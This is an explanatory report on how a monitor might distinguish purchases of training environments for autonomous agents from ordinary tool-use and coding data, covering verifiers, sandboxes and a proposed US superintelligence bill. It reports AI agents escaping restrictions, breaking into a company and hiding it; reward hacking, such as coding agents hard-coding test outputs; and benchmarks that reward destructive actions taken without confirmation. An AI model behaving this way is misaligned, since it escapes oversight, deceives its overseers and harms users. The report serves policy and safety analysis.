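# Telling Purchases for Autonomous Agent Training Apart from Ordinary Tool-Use Data Purchases

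## What are the two kinds of purchase, and why tell them apart?

AI developers buy some of their training material from outside vendors. Some of it teaches a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to use a piece of software correctly when a person asks for something. Other material trains a model to complete a whole job by itself, choosing each step based on the last. Some researchers want to restrict highly autonomous AI without restricting AI tools, and anyone enforcing such a restriction would like to know which kind of material a developer is buying. They could learn something from the developer's orders, but it is harder to say how much, because developers buy both kinds for products they sell openly.

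Two invented orders show the contrast. In the first, a developer buys 50,000 examples of correct function calls. Each example contains a user's request, a list of functions the model may use, and the correct response. If the request is "What will the weather be in Oslo on Friday?", the correct response is the name of the weather function with the city and date filled in. The vendor delivers the examples as a large text file.

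In the other, a developer buys 300 office tasks set in a simulated company. The company has a mail system, a ledger, spreadsheets and a customer database, all filled with made-up records. A typical task asks the model to find a supplier's unpaid invoices, compare them with the delivery notes, correct the one with the wrong tax rate and write to the supplier. When the model stops, a program checks the ledger and the outbox and gives a score.

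The office order would be unremarkable. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people in the trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and mostly heard prices of $200 to $2,000 a task. At those prices, the 300 tasks would cost $60,000 to $600,000, before the cost of building the company's software. Contracts in this market often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

### The vocabulary of the trade

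A *tool call* is a structured request by a model to run a function or program, such as a search or a database query. *Tool-use data* are examples that teach a model when and how to make such requests. The 50,000 function calls are close to a pure example. An *agent* is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, acting and reading the results without a person directing each step.

Agents also make tool calls, sometimes hundreds in one job, so finding tool calls in an order reveals little about which kind of purchase it is. Who acts on the result matters more. Someone who asks a chatbot for Friday's forecast reads it and decides what to do about their picnic. An agent organising the picnic reads the forecast itself and, if rain is expected, finds a hall and books it.

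The simulated company is an *environment*, which is the software a model acts in during training, including the actions it may take and the data they affect. It is also a *stateful sandbox*, which means it is isolated from real systems, its files and databases change as the model works, and the developer can reset them for another try. A *task* in such an environment consists of an instruction and a *verifier*, which many vendors call a grader. The verifier is a program, test suite or scoring model that automatically checks whether the model did the job. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of a model's or person's actions and observations on one task.

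Vendors don't use the word "environment" consistently. Barber and Denain found that some people in the trade use it for a single software container with one task, while others use it for a whole collection of containers. A replica of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. An invoice for 300 environments could therefore cover about the same amount of training material as an invoice for one.

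Developers use the material mainly in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a model imitates given examples, so a file of correct function calls can be used as is, and one good trajectory for a task can be enough. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model attempts the same task many times, the verifier scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. RL needs attempts with different scores. If all 64 attempts at a task fail, or all 64 succeed, an algorithm that compares them learns nothing. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time.

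Tool-use data is not always used for SFT, nor environments for RL. A developer can run a model on the 300 office tasks, keep the successful trajectories and fine-tune another model on them. It can also skip training and use the tasks as a benchmark for models it already has. An employee of one vendor estimated that requests for RL were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking. That would make benchmarking an unlikely purpose for any one order, but the estimate is one person's impression of one company's customers.

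The vendor may not know whether customers use a purchase for reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. When Barber and Denain asked a founder how customers divided their use between the two, the founder thought the question "pretty hard to answer". This is a smaller problem for telling agents from tools than it sounds, because fine-tuning on long office trajectories also trains an agent. But the order is evidence of what a developer could teach a model, and only indirect evidence of what the model will do.

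### Why anyone would want to know

The distinction matters mostly because of proposals to allow AI tools and hold back autonomous general agents. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed rules for doing this in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and would allow powerful tools that don't combine all three. Enforcement would rely heavily on limits on computing power. In the same year, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and colleagues published a research plan for "Scientist AI", a system to build in place of general agents. It would form explanations of the world from data and use them to answer questions, but would have no goals of its own to act on.

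Purchases matter because autonomy is hard to check. Large amounts of computing leave traces in chips and electricity bills, but a training run of a given size can produce either a model that answers questions or one that carries out tasks for hours. Tests can tell the two apart only once the model exists. A developer that wants to train a model in a simulated company needs the simulation first, so someone who saw the order could learn of the plan before there was a model to test.

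Even so, the view would be partial, because developers also build environments in-house, and one founder says this is becoming more common. Barber and Denain list keeping training priorities confidential among the reasons. That is ordinary commercial caution, but a developer with something to hide could also build in-house to avoid appearing in vendors' sales records.

### Three different things to look for

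Suppose that a regulator, an auditor or an outside researcher did get to see orders. Before this monitor can ask how well the orders separate the guilty from the innocent, someone has to say what guilt consists of. There are at least three candidates:

1. *Any agent training.* The monitor wants to find every developer that trains a model to act over several steps without step-by-step direction, whatever the job.
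2. *Training of long-horizon general agents.* A long-horizon task is one with many dependent steps, and researchers usually measure it by how long a skilled person would take. The monitor wants developers whose models are learning to do long jobs across many kinds of work, and has no interest in a narrow assistant.
3. *A concealed breach of a rule.* The developer is subject to a restriction, trains an agent that the restriction forbids, and hides it.

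Suppose each of the 300 office tasks would take a skilled clerk about twenty minutes, and the buyer sells bookkeeping software and has announced an automated bookkeeper. A monitor looking for any agent training would flag the order, because it contains an environment, automatic scoring and tasks with many steps. A monitor looking for long-horizon general agents should probably not flag it, because twenty minutes is short and bookkeeping is only one trade. A monitor looking for a concealed breach would find none, because the firm broke no rule and announced its product in advance.

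A different buyer could place exactly the same order through an intermediary, having assured a regulator, under a binding rule, that it trains only question-answering tools. The same 300 tasks would then be serious evidence of a concealed breach. The rule, the assurance and the intermediary make the difference, and a monitor who studied only the training material would miss all three.

Much confusion about detecting agent training could come from switching between these targets. A feature such as automatic scoring may be good evidence that somebody is training an agent but almost no evidence that they are cheating, because honest developers buy it too.

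Concealed breach of a tools-only rule is a hypothetical offence for now, because no government appears to have such a rule in force. Nobody appears to have published a test of a purchase-based detector with error rates measured on real orders either. Anyone who claims that such a detector works is extrapolating from what the two kinds of material look like.

### The trouble with writing the line down

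The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, gives some idea of what happens when legislators try to define dangerous abilities. It is not law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Although the bill is not a tools-only rule, its drafters, like those of a tools-only rule, had to describe a kind of system closely enough that a developer can tell whether it is building one.

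According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A separate, temporary pause would cover systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations. Unlike the ban, the pause uses a number that an engineer can calculate. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had set clear rules. After that, a firm could develop or sell such systems only with a charter from the department.

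Small changes in wording greatly change which systems the ban covers. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied it to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to press accounts, the introduced bill covers only systems that exceed human performance. A model as good as a competent professional at most things would be banned under the earlier wording but not the later one.

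The early summary also covered systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Any tools-only rule would face the same difficulty, because a programmer can quickly turn a model that makes reliable tool calls into a basic agent by writing a short loop that feeds each result back to it. If the rule covers easily modified systems, the 50,000 function calls might no longer be permitted, but if it doesn't, it is easy to get round.

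The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is the part closest to a monitor's problem. Del Schlangen, writing in *Reason* in November 2026, reports that the term covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

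Schlangen objects that AI already in use has these traits. The best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who said when announcing it that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with most of the speed-up due to the use of AI in research. One could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen notes that the text uses "automate" without any such qualifier.

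On the wording he reports, the objection looks right about the bill's reach, but it is less clear whether that reach is a mistake. The sponsors argue that companies have already lost control of systems they are running. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, issued by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on 3 September, reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents broke into the company Hugging Face to find the answers to an assignment and tried to hide what they were doing.

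According to the same release, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which makes most sense if the sponsors expected to find such capabilities in existing systems. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. He and Sanders may well have meant to cover the leading models of 2026 and exempt most others, but the phrase "could lead to" is too broad to exempt them reliably.

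Others object to the policy itself. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF (2026), called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical and scientific progress. Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. When asked how that would work, he referred to the larger bill. Schlangen found that the larger bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

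None of the five traits in these accounts is autonomy, which makes them awkward to apply to purchase orders. The incidents that alarmed the sponsors involved agents working unsupervised, but the traits concern what a system can accomplish, so a monitor would have to read orders for their subject matter. Barber and Denain mention that one company, Prime Intellect, offers bounties for environments that include AI research tasks, such as a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. An order for three hundred of those tasks would bear directly on the first trait, but the same number of bookkeeping tasks would have no obvious bearing on any of the five, even though they are agentic too.

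Leaving the compute-based pause aside, an inspector enforcing the precursor list might allow the purchase of the simulated company but block a text file of training data for a programming assistant. If the assistant's users are AI researchers and it makes them much faster, its developer has arguably built something that greatly accelerates AI research, and may have done so using only examples of good code and correct function calls.

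## What is in an order for ordinary tool-use or coding data?

An inspector who opened either of those text files would find thousands of short, similar records. In an invented example from a function-calling order, a library member asks, "Is *Middlemarch* on the shelf at the Eastside branch?" The record then lists the functions the model may use. `search_catalogue` takes a required title and an optional branch, and `renew_loan` takes a card number and a barcode. The correct call is `search_catalogue(title="Middlemarch", branch="Eastside")`. The catalogue returns two copies, one out on loan, and the model tells the member that there is one left.

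A full tool-use record has five parts: the request, the functions with their parameters, the call, the returned value and the final answer. Some datasets leave out the last two. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Salesforce made its xLAM function-calling data. Those records, like the 50,000 invented ones, stop at the correct call, so they don't show a model reacting to a result. *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that includes the tools' responses and the final reply. Agents depend on tool results, so their presence in a file is a small clue to what a developer could teach with it.

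Some requests need several function calls at once, such as a question about the weather in both Palo Alto and Paris. For others, the model shouldn't call any function. When Liu and colleagues trained their own models, they added 8,000 examples with a necessary function or parameter removed, to teach the models to say they couldn't help.

Coding-assistant data come in similarly small pieces. An instruction-and-answer record might pair a request for a Python function that removes duplicate addresses from a mailing list with the function itself. For a completion record, the vendor cuts a few lines out of a program, and the model has to supply them from the code before and after the gap. An edit record might contain a function that crashes when a list is empty, a corrected version, and a sentence explaining that the old code divided by the length of the list. Unlike coding environments, none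 of these records gives the model a whole code repository to work in.

### What the buyer specifies

Contracts for tool-use and coding data are mostly private, but published datasets suggest what a buyer would have to specify. A hypothetical tool-use order might ask for 60,000 records in JSON, a common text format for structured data, with requests in English and Spanish. The vendor would have to draw on at least 3,000 functions and offer the model four or five in each record. One request in twenty would have to be impossible to satisfy, and no more than 5% of the records in a random sample could contain errors. For coding data, the buyer would also list the programming languages and say whether each answer should come with tests.

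Most of these figures are close to real ones. The xLAM release has about 60,000 records and 3,673 functions. Conversations in the tool-calling data of *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) have an average of 4.4 tools available, and the pipeline in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) makes 5% of its requests unanswerable. Three people inspected 600 of the xLAM records and found minor problems in 28 (4.7%), so the release would have narrowly met the invented limit.

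A set of 3,000 functions is weak evidence that a buyer is training a general agent. The xLAM functions cover 21 categories, including sports, education and finance, because a model trained only on restaurant bookings may struggle with stock prices. Anyone selling a chatbot that connects to customers' own software has the same reason to want variety.

### How vendors make and check it

People write little of this data by hand. Liu and colleagues started with 16,464 web services from an existing collection and removed those that were broken or badly documented. They added 134 Python functions to the 3,539 services that remained. They then gave language models descriptions of some functions and asked the models to write plausible requests with the correct function calls.

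Each record had to pass three checks. The format check discarded records that a program couldn't read, or that called a function or used a parameter that didn't exist. The execution check ran the call and discarded the record if the call failed. For the semantic check, another language model compared the request with the call and its result. It would reject, for example, a record in which the user had asked for two things and the call dealt with only one.

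Of 40,000 attempts by the weakest of the four generating models, only 13,769 passed all the checks. The execution check removed 15,496, more than the other two checks combined. For the best model, 33,659 of 40,000 attempts passed, and the released data come from the best two models. When the researchers put rejected records back into the training data, the resulting models did worse, particularly the smaller one.

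Checking data by running code is at least as old for coding data as for tool-use data. For *Code Llama* (2023), Meta had a model write tests for programming questions, generated ten solutions to each question and kept the first that passed. This produced about 14,000 questions, each with tests and a solution. *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) has 5 million samples, with unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and check what it does), the results of running the code, and a language model's judgments of the code's quality.

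"Has a verifier" is therefore too coarse a feature. A monitor who flagged every order that mentioned automatic verification would flag some of the most ordinary function-calling data on the market. It would be better to ask whether the buyer needs to receive the verifier. In the xLAM case, the verifier checks the records and the buyer can do without it once they have passed, whereas the buyer of the 300 office tasks needs it for training.

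Even this improved test is sometimes wrong. A buyer of coding data that includes tests could throw away the answers, let a model write its own and reward the ones that pass. That would be reinforcement learning with a purchased verifier, but the model would still answer only one question at a time.

Makers of ordinary chatbots also have reasons to want such scoring. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), which describes a small conversational model, reports that fine-tuning on examples followed by reinforcement learning improved tool calling most. But the examples made the model worse at conversation, so the developers used only reinforcement learning.

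### Conversations that change a database

Customer service is harder to classify. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests models as service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 functions, seven of which can change the records. A language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange, the customer wants whichever saves more money.

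The conversation can take any course. At the end, a program checks whether the database exactly matches the expected state and whether the replies contain the necessary information, in this case two sums of money. The model gets one point if both checks pass and zero otherwise.

τ-bench is a stateful environment with a verifier, and the model decides for itself which functions to call. The customer states what she wants, supplies details and agrees to changes, but she never sees the calls. If a developer bought 10,000 such tasks to train on, the order would count as agent training. Like the bookkeeping tasks, though, these are too short and narrow to suggest a long-horizon general agent.

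*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used ranking of models that contains a similar-looking case. The ranking's tests range from single calls to tasks with several steps and a changing state. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) analyzes the multi-turn part in detail. The basic multi-turn set has 200 conversations and uses eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a car. After every user message, a program compares the state of these services with the state the correct calls would have produced.

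The model solutions to those 200 conversations contain 1,142 calls in response to 734 user messages, or about 1.6 per message. A script simulates a user who directs nearly every step. This set therefore belongs mostly on the tool-use side, despite its changing state and automatic scoring.

The scoring complicates that verdict, because the script can't answer questions and a model that stops to ask "Shall I delete this file?" fails the turn. Kovalenko and Redchych found that 322 of the 734 turns require at least one destructive call, which they define as one that is hard to undo or affects other people, such as deleting a file, sending a message or placing an order. The reference solutions never ask for confirmation first. τ-bench has a milder version of the problem, since a model can get full marks for processing a return the customer never confirmed, although the shop's rules forbid this.

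This matters mainly because researchers train on these sets as well as test with them. *Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 100 of the Berkeley conversations for reinforcement learning, and *LEAP* (2026) used 130 for training and 60 for testing. Such training could teach an ordinary assistant to act without asking, a step towards autonomy that its developer may not have intended. The pressure to do so is probably slight, since in earlier work by Kovalenko and Redchych, a model that had learned to confirm before destructive calls lost only about 1.5 points on the Berkeley set.

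*APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest of the three cases to classify, because the researchers used an environment, τ-bench's simulated shop and airline, to produce a text file. They first had language models write tasks, each with the correct sequence of actions. They checked these by running them, testing them against the company's rules and submitting them to a panel of other models. One model then played the customer and another the service agent. The researchers kept a conversation only if the final database and the replies were correct.

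The 5,000 released APIGen-MT conversations contain an average of seven tool calls and six customer messages, or about 1.2 calls per message. This is fewer than in the Berkeley set, so a monitor who only counted calls would place APIGen-MT further towards the tool-use side, which seems wrong because a Berkeley user mostly asks for particular actions, while APIGen-MT customers explain a problem and leave the model to work out what the rules allow. The count is useful, but somebody also has to read a few conversations to see whether the user or the model is making the decisions.

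An invoice for APIGen-MT would list 5,000 multi-turn tool-use conversations, with no environment and no verifier. Yet the researchers' largest model, trained by imitation on these conversations and some other tool-use and agent data, succeeded on 56.2% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 38.2% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model of the same size. The dataset belongs with τ-bench, as training material for a narrow agent, even though it is delivered like the 50,000 function calls.

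### Tool-use data since 2025

Much of the newer tool-use data resembles the three cases, which looked unusual when they appeared. The earlier open datasets that Xu and colleagues list have between 5,000 and about 310,000 records, and some contain tool responses that a language model made up. Their own dataset, Toucan, has 1.5 million records, with real responses from 495 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. The tasks are still small, and most of the pipeline calls for no more than three tools at a time.

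Environments are now a common way to produce this data, even for small models. For the compact model in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), an AI agent collected real information from the internet, stored it in a local database and wrote working tools around it. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) released 30,395 trajectories from environments that can be restored to their starting state. Each trajectory passed an automatic check, and the average one has just over six tool calls.

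Their experiment also suggests how much a buyer loses by taking the trajectories without the environments. Fine-tuning on the trajectories alone raised a model's score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, from 52.4 to 85.1. The researchers then restarted the model at chosen points in the environments, let it try alternative decisions and trained it to prefer those that led to success. This added 3.1 points. On two other benchmarks, most of the gain also came from the trajectories. For short jobs, trajectories stored as text can evidently provide most of the improvement, though longer jobs might give a different result.

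For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple generated 458,752 tasks in 64 invented apps with 10,472 functions. Each task has an instruction, a starting database and a verifier, and the model has to finish it without consulting a user. The researchers point out that a developer could use the tasks directly for reinforcement learning. That would have been too expensive for the 849 models they needed to train to compare data mixtures, so they had a stronger model attempt each task up to four times and fine-tuned their models on its successful attempts.

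A vendor could use the same material to sell either the environments or a file of successful attempts, and the absence of a user is better evidence of autonomy than the form of delivery. The researchers also found that, as the amount of data grew, adding new apps and databases helped more than adding tasks to existing apps. Buyers of either product will therefore probably ask for more functions as their budgets grow, which makes a large number of functions even weaker evidence of an unusual purpose.

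Developers that build their own environments may still buy the data that goes in them. seanzcai, who offers services to data companies, reports in the commentary *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* that some AI labs order packaged containers with tool calls and scoring functions, while many need only raw data for their own systems. Those labs could order a few thousand made-up invoices and delivery notes to fill a simulated company.

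## What do stateful sandboxes and automated verifiers reveal?

Made-up invoices can be used to train an agent if the model can work on them, make mistakes and start again from the same point. This requires a resettable sandbox and a verifier that scores the result. An order for both doesn't prove that the buyer is training an agent, because testing a model requires the same equipment.

### One attempt at one task

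Take the supplier task in the simulated company, in which the model has to find the invoice with the wrong tax rate, correct it and write to the supplier. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains how to run reinforcement learning on tasks in Harbor, a common format for agent tasks. Applied to the supplier task, the process would go like this:

1. *Reset.* The training program starts a fresh copy of the company, with the wrong tax rate in the ledger and nothing in the outbox, and gives the model its instruction.
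2. *Action.* The model makes a tool call, perhaps a search for the supplier's unpaid invoices.
3. *Changed state and observation.* The sandbox runs the call and returns the result. A search leaves the ledger as it was, but a correction changes it, and later searches will show the new figure.
4. *Repetition.* The model goes on acting and reading results until it stops or reaches a limit. The guide's example allows 25 rounds of tool calls.
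5. *Score.* The verifier runs once, inspects the ledger and the outbox, and returns a number, such as 1 for success or 0 for failure.
6. *Update.* The training program collects several attempts at the task (eight in the guide's example), compares their scores and adjusts the model.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly released training system, sets out the arithmetic of the update in a popular method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The program gives each attempt an "advantage":

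advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The program makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

Every step up to the score would be the same if the developer were only testing a finished model. Updating the model afterward makes the process training. The developer normally does that on its own computers with its own software, so an inspector won't find it in the vendor's delivery note.

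### What the vendor delivers

Harbor's *Task Structure* describes a task as a small folder. The folder holds the instruction, a configuration file with settings such as time limits and memory, files for building a container (packaged software that runs in isolation), and a test script that must write the score to a reward file. The vendor can add a reference solution, and running it is a quick way to check that the task is possible and that the verifier accepts a correct answer.

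A simulated company also needs starting data and a tool interface. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes containers built with tools from the company HUD. In these containers, a server on top of the application lists the available tools, turns each call into an action and returns the result. The system also records every call and observation. Developers can use those records for debugging or later training, so even a test run can produce training data.

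A monitor who searched invoices for containers would miss some environments. Barber and Denain note that environments on Prime Intellect's public hub use a lighter software library instead, and that most mathematics problems need no environment because the model doesn't have to use tools.

A request for an environment that can be reset is a better clue to a training purchase than a request for a container. Hugging Face's *Simulation vs Production Mode* describes OpenEnv, a shared standard for environments that can run in two modes. In simulation mode, a controlling program can reset the environment, advance it one action at a time and read the rewards. Production mode, which is for live service, removes the web controls for resetting and stepping. A firm that only wants to connect a chatbot to its booking system has no use for those controls. A buyer who asks for them probably wants to train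 or test a model, but the same controls serve both purposes.

### How the verifier decides

In a coding task, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests. The model changes the program, and the attempt succeeds if the tests pass. This check takes few resources and is repeatable, but the tests cover only what their writer thought of. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes how a coding agent can learn to read the tests and write the expected outputs into the program, which then passes every test but fails on real inputs.

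For office work, a program can compare records, as in τ-bench. The verifier in *Agent World Model* (2026) inspects the database before and after the attempt. In the supplier task, it might check that one tax rate was corrected and nothing else in the ledger changed. *PhoneWorld* (2026) uses a similar method for phone apps, with a program that checks the model's final answer or looks for the right records in the app's database. Faults in the simulation can make the verdict wrong. *Agent World Model* mentions incomplete updates and timeouts, either of which could cause good work to be marked as a failure.

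Comparing records won't show whether the letter to the supplier is good, so the vendor can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria in ordinary language, and have another model judge which criteria the letter meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score is the total weight of the desirable criteria that the response meets and the undesirable criteria that it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

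Suppose the letter should name the right invoice (weight 4), state the correct tax rate (3) and ask for a new invoice (2), and should not promise an unapproved payment (3). A letter that forgets to ask for the new invoice but gets everything else right scores (4 + 3 + 3) ÷ 12, or about 0.83.

The judging model makes mistakes too. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested several such verifiers on 2,464 human-judged criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks. With one inexpensive judging model, their own verifier reached an F1 score of 0.864. F1 combines the share of criteria marked as met that really were met with the share of met criteria that the verifier found, and a perfect score is 1. An F1 of 0.864 may be good enough for a test, but a model in training makes thousands of attempts and can learn which of the verifier's mistakes earn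 it reward.

The type of verifier is some evidence of what the model is supposed to do. If the verifier checks for changes in a database, the model can succeed only by changing something. A user may still have asked for each change, as in the Berkeley conversations. A rubric is weaker evidence that the developer is training an agent. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reports that OpenAI gathered more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for judging answers about health. A developer could use those rubrics to train a chatbot that never reads or changes a patient's records.

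### How public code becomes an environment

Kourabi and Patel say that coding environments are in the highest demand. Two public projects show how to make them in bulk.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from more than 30,000 code repositories written mostly in Python. Each pull request was linked to an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature. The researchers kept a pull request if the project had accepted it, it resolved only one issue, and it changed both the program and its tests, in no more than 15 files. About 153,400 candidates remained.

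The next step was to get old versions of these programs running again. A language model read each project's installation notes, wrote a setup recipe and revised it when something failed. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.

The researchers then ran the tests from each pull request before and after applying the human programmer's fix. They kept a pull request only if at least one test failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and no other test broke. This left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, or just under 5% of the original pull requests. In each task, the model gets the issue and the unrepaired program, and the tests are used to check whether its fix works.

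Some tasks are still unfair because the tests may require a detail that is missing from the issue. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to spot faulty tests, but it was right only 67% of the time. They attached its predictions to the tasks as labels and left the filtering to buyers and other users.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, worked in the opposite order. They first got current versions of 128 Python repositories running, then broke them in four ways:

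- A language model put mistakes into a function or rewrote it from its description.
- A program made mechanical changes, such as removing a loop.
- A language model undid improvements from old pull requests.
- The researchers combined several smaller bugs into one task.

A bug qualified only if it made at least one previously passing test fail. About half of the candidates did, yielding 50,137 tasks. The whole collection cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

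At that price, a developer who can use public code hardly needs a vendor. Private code is harder to get, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups partly to turn their repositories into environments. They point out that a lab could first mine a private repository's old pull requests and then add artificial bugs. The paperwork for such a deal would describe only a company's old source code, with no mention of a sandbox or verifier.

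### Order terms that point to reinforcement learning

A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, because the advantage formula gives each of them zero. A buyer who plans to use this kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs tasks on which the model's attempts get different scores.

Suppose that a model solves a task in 2% of its attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 64 attempts include at least one success and at least one failure is:

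1 − 0.98^64 − 0.02^64 ≈ 0.73

The chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^64, or about 0.27. The chance that every attempt succeeds, 0.02^64, is practically zero. The same calculation gives the following illustrative chances of a mixed group in other cases. They were not measured in real training runs.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
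| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The table explains the minimum success rate of 2–3% that people in the industry gave Barber and Denain. Some of them put it as one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One person also suggested that a buyer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The table doesn't explain this, since 64 attempts at such a task would almost certainly still include both successes and failures. Presumably the buyer would rather use the computing power on harder tasks.

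seanzcai gives a similar rule. A model that fails on its first attempt but has a 30% chance of at least one success in 30 can learn from the task. If it still has no success after 200 attempts, the vendor has built a benchmark. On the assumption of independent attempts, the first case works out at about 1.2% per attempt, so a group of 64 would be mixed roughly half the time. The cut-off at 200 is less reliable than it looks, because a model with a true pass rate of 0.5% would fail 200 times in a row more than a third of the time.

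This arithmetic and the mechanics of training let us infer which purchase terms would suggest reinforcement learning, but the inference isn't based on data from real orders.

The best clue would be a required range of pass rates on the buyer's own model. Reinforcement learning depends on how often the model in training succeeds, so a buyer who specifies "between 3% and 70% on our current model" is probably planning to train that model. Supervised fine-tuning usually depends on whether a stronger model or a person can produce a good example. For a public benchmark, the vendor would test the tasks on several leading models.

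Repeated work to prevent reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, is another clue. Patel and Kourabi describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down. Training makes such accidental tricks more common because they earn high scores. A founder told Barber and Denain that checking a verifier against them takes "many many iterations". If a contract requires the vendor to keep repairing verifiers for months as new tricks appear, the model is probably changing during that time.

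Training also requires many fresh sandboxes. Ruan, Griggs and colleagues (2025) explain that every attempt needs its own container, and that a training system may have to manage hundreds at once. At 64 attempts per task, one pass through the order's 300 office tasks would take 19,200 attempts. If each attempt lasted ten minutes, one sandbox would need 133 days to finish, while 500 running in parallel would need less than seven hours. A buyer who insists on fast resets and hundreds of parallel copies is planning some large job.

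A less obvious clue is who controls the model during an attempt. In Hugging Face's Harbor guide, the training program must generate every turn with the model being trained and record the probabilities behind its choices. Harbor also lets a vendor install a complete agent inside the container, but that agent uses its own model and leaves only a trajectory. The trajectory could be used for testing or fine-tuning, but not for the guide's reinforcement learning method. An order that requires the buyer's own software to control each turn is therefore somewhat more likely to be for training.

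### How well the inference holds up

A real order shows that the pass-rate clue can fail. *Building Production-Grade Web Environments for Computer-Use Agent RL Training*, by the vendor Turing, describes an order for which it supplied more than 500 tasks on simulated shopping and food-delivery sites. Turing ran a leading agent on each task ten times and aimed for half of the tasks to be "hard", meaning the agent succeeded fewer than two times. The client wanted the tasks both to train agents by reinforcement learning and to evaluate them.

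This order was explicitly for training, but the account mentions no minimum pass rate and describes the agent only as state-of-the-art, so it may not have been the client's own. Ten attempts would be too few to confirm a 2% minimum anyway. A model that solves a task 2% of the time will fail all ten attempts about 82% of the time, so ten failures can't show whether the task is impossible or just very hard for the model.

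Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless*, another vendor's account, reports that labs usually ask for tasks with a success rate below 30% within five attempts. Someone buying a benchmark would also want a maximum success rate, because a test that every model passes is useless. A minimum success rate does point to training, but vendors may never hear of it.

A buyer can apply the floor after delivery. The *DAPO* system drops any task on which all attempts get the same score, then samples more tasks until it has a full batch. Adding this step raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. It also wastes some tasks, which matters more when each task costs $2,000 than when it costs $200.

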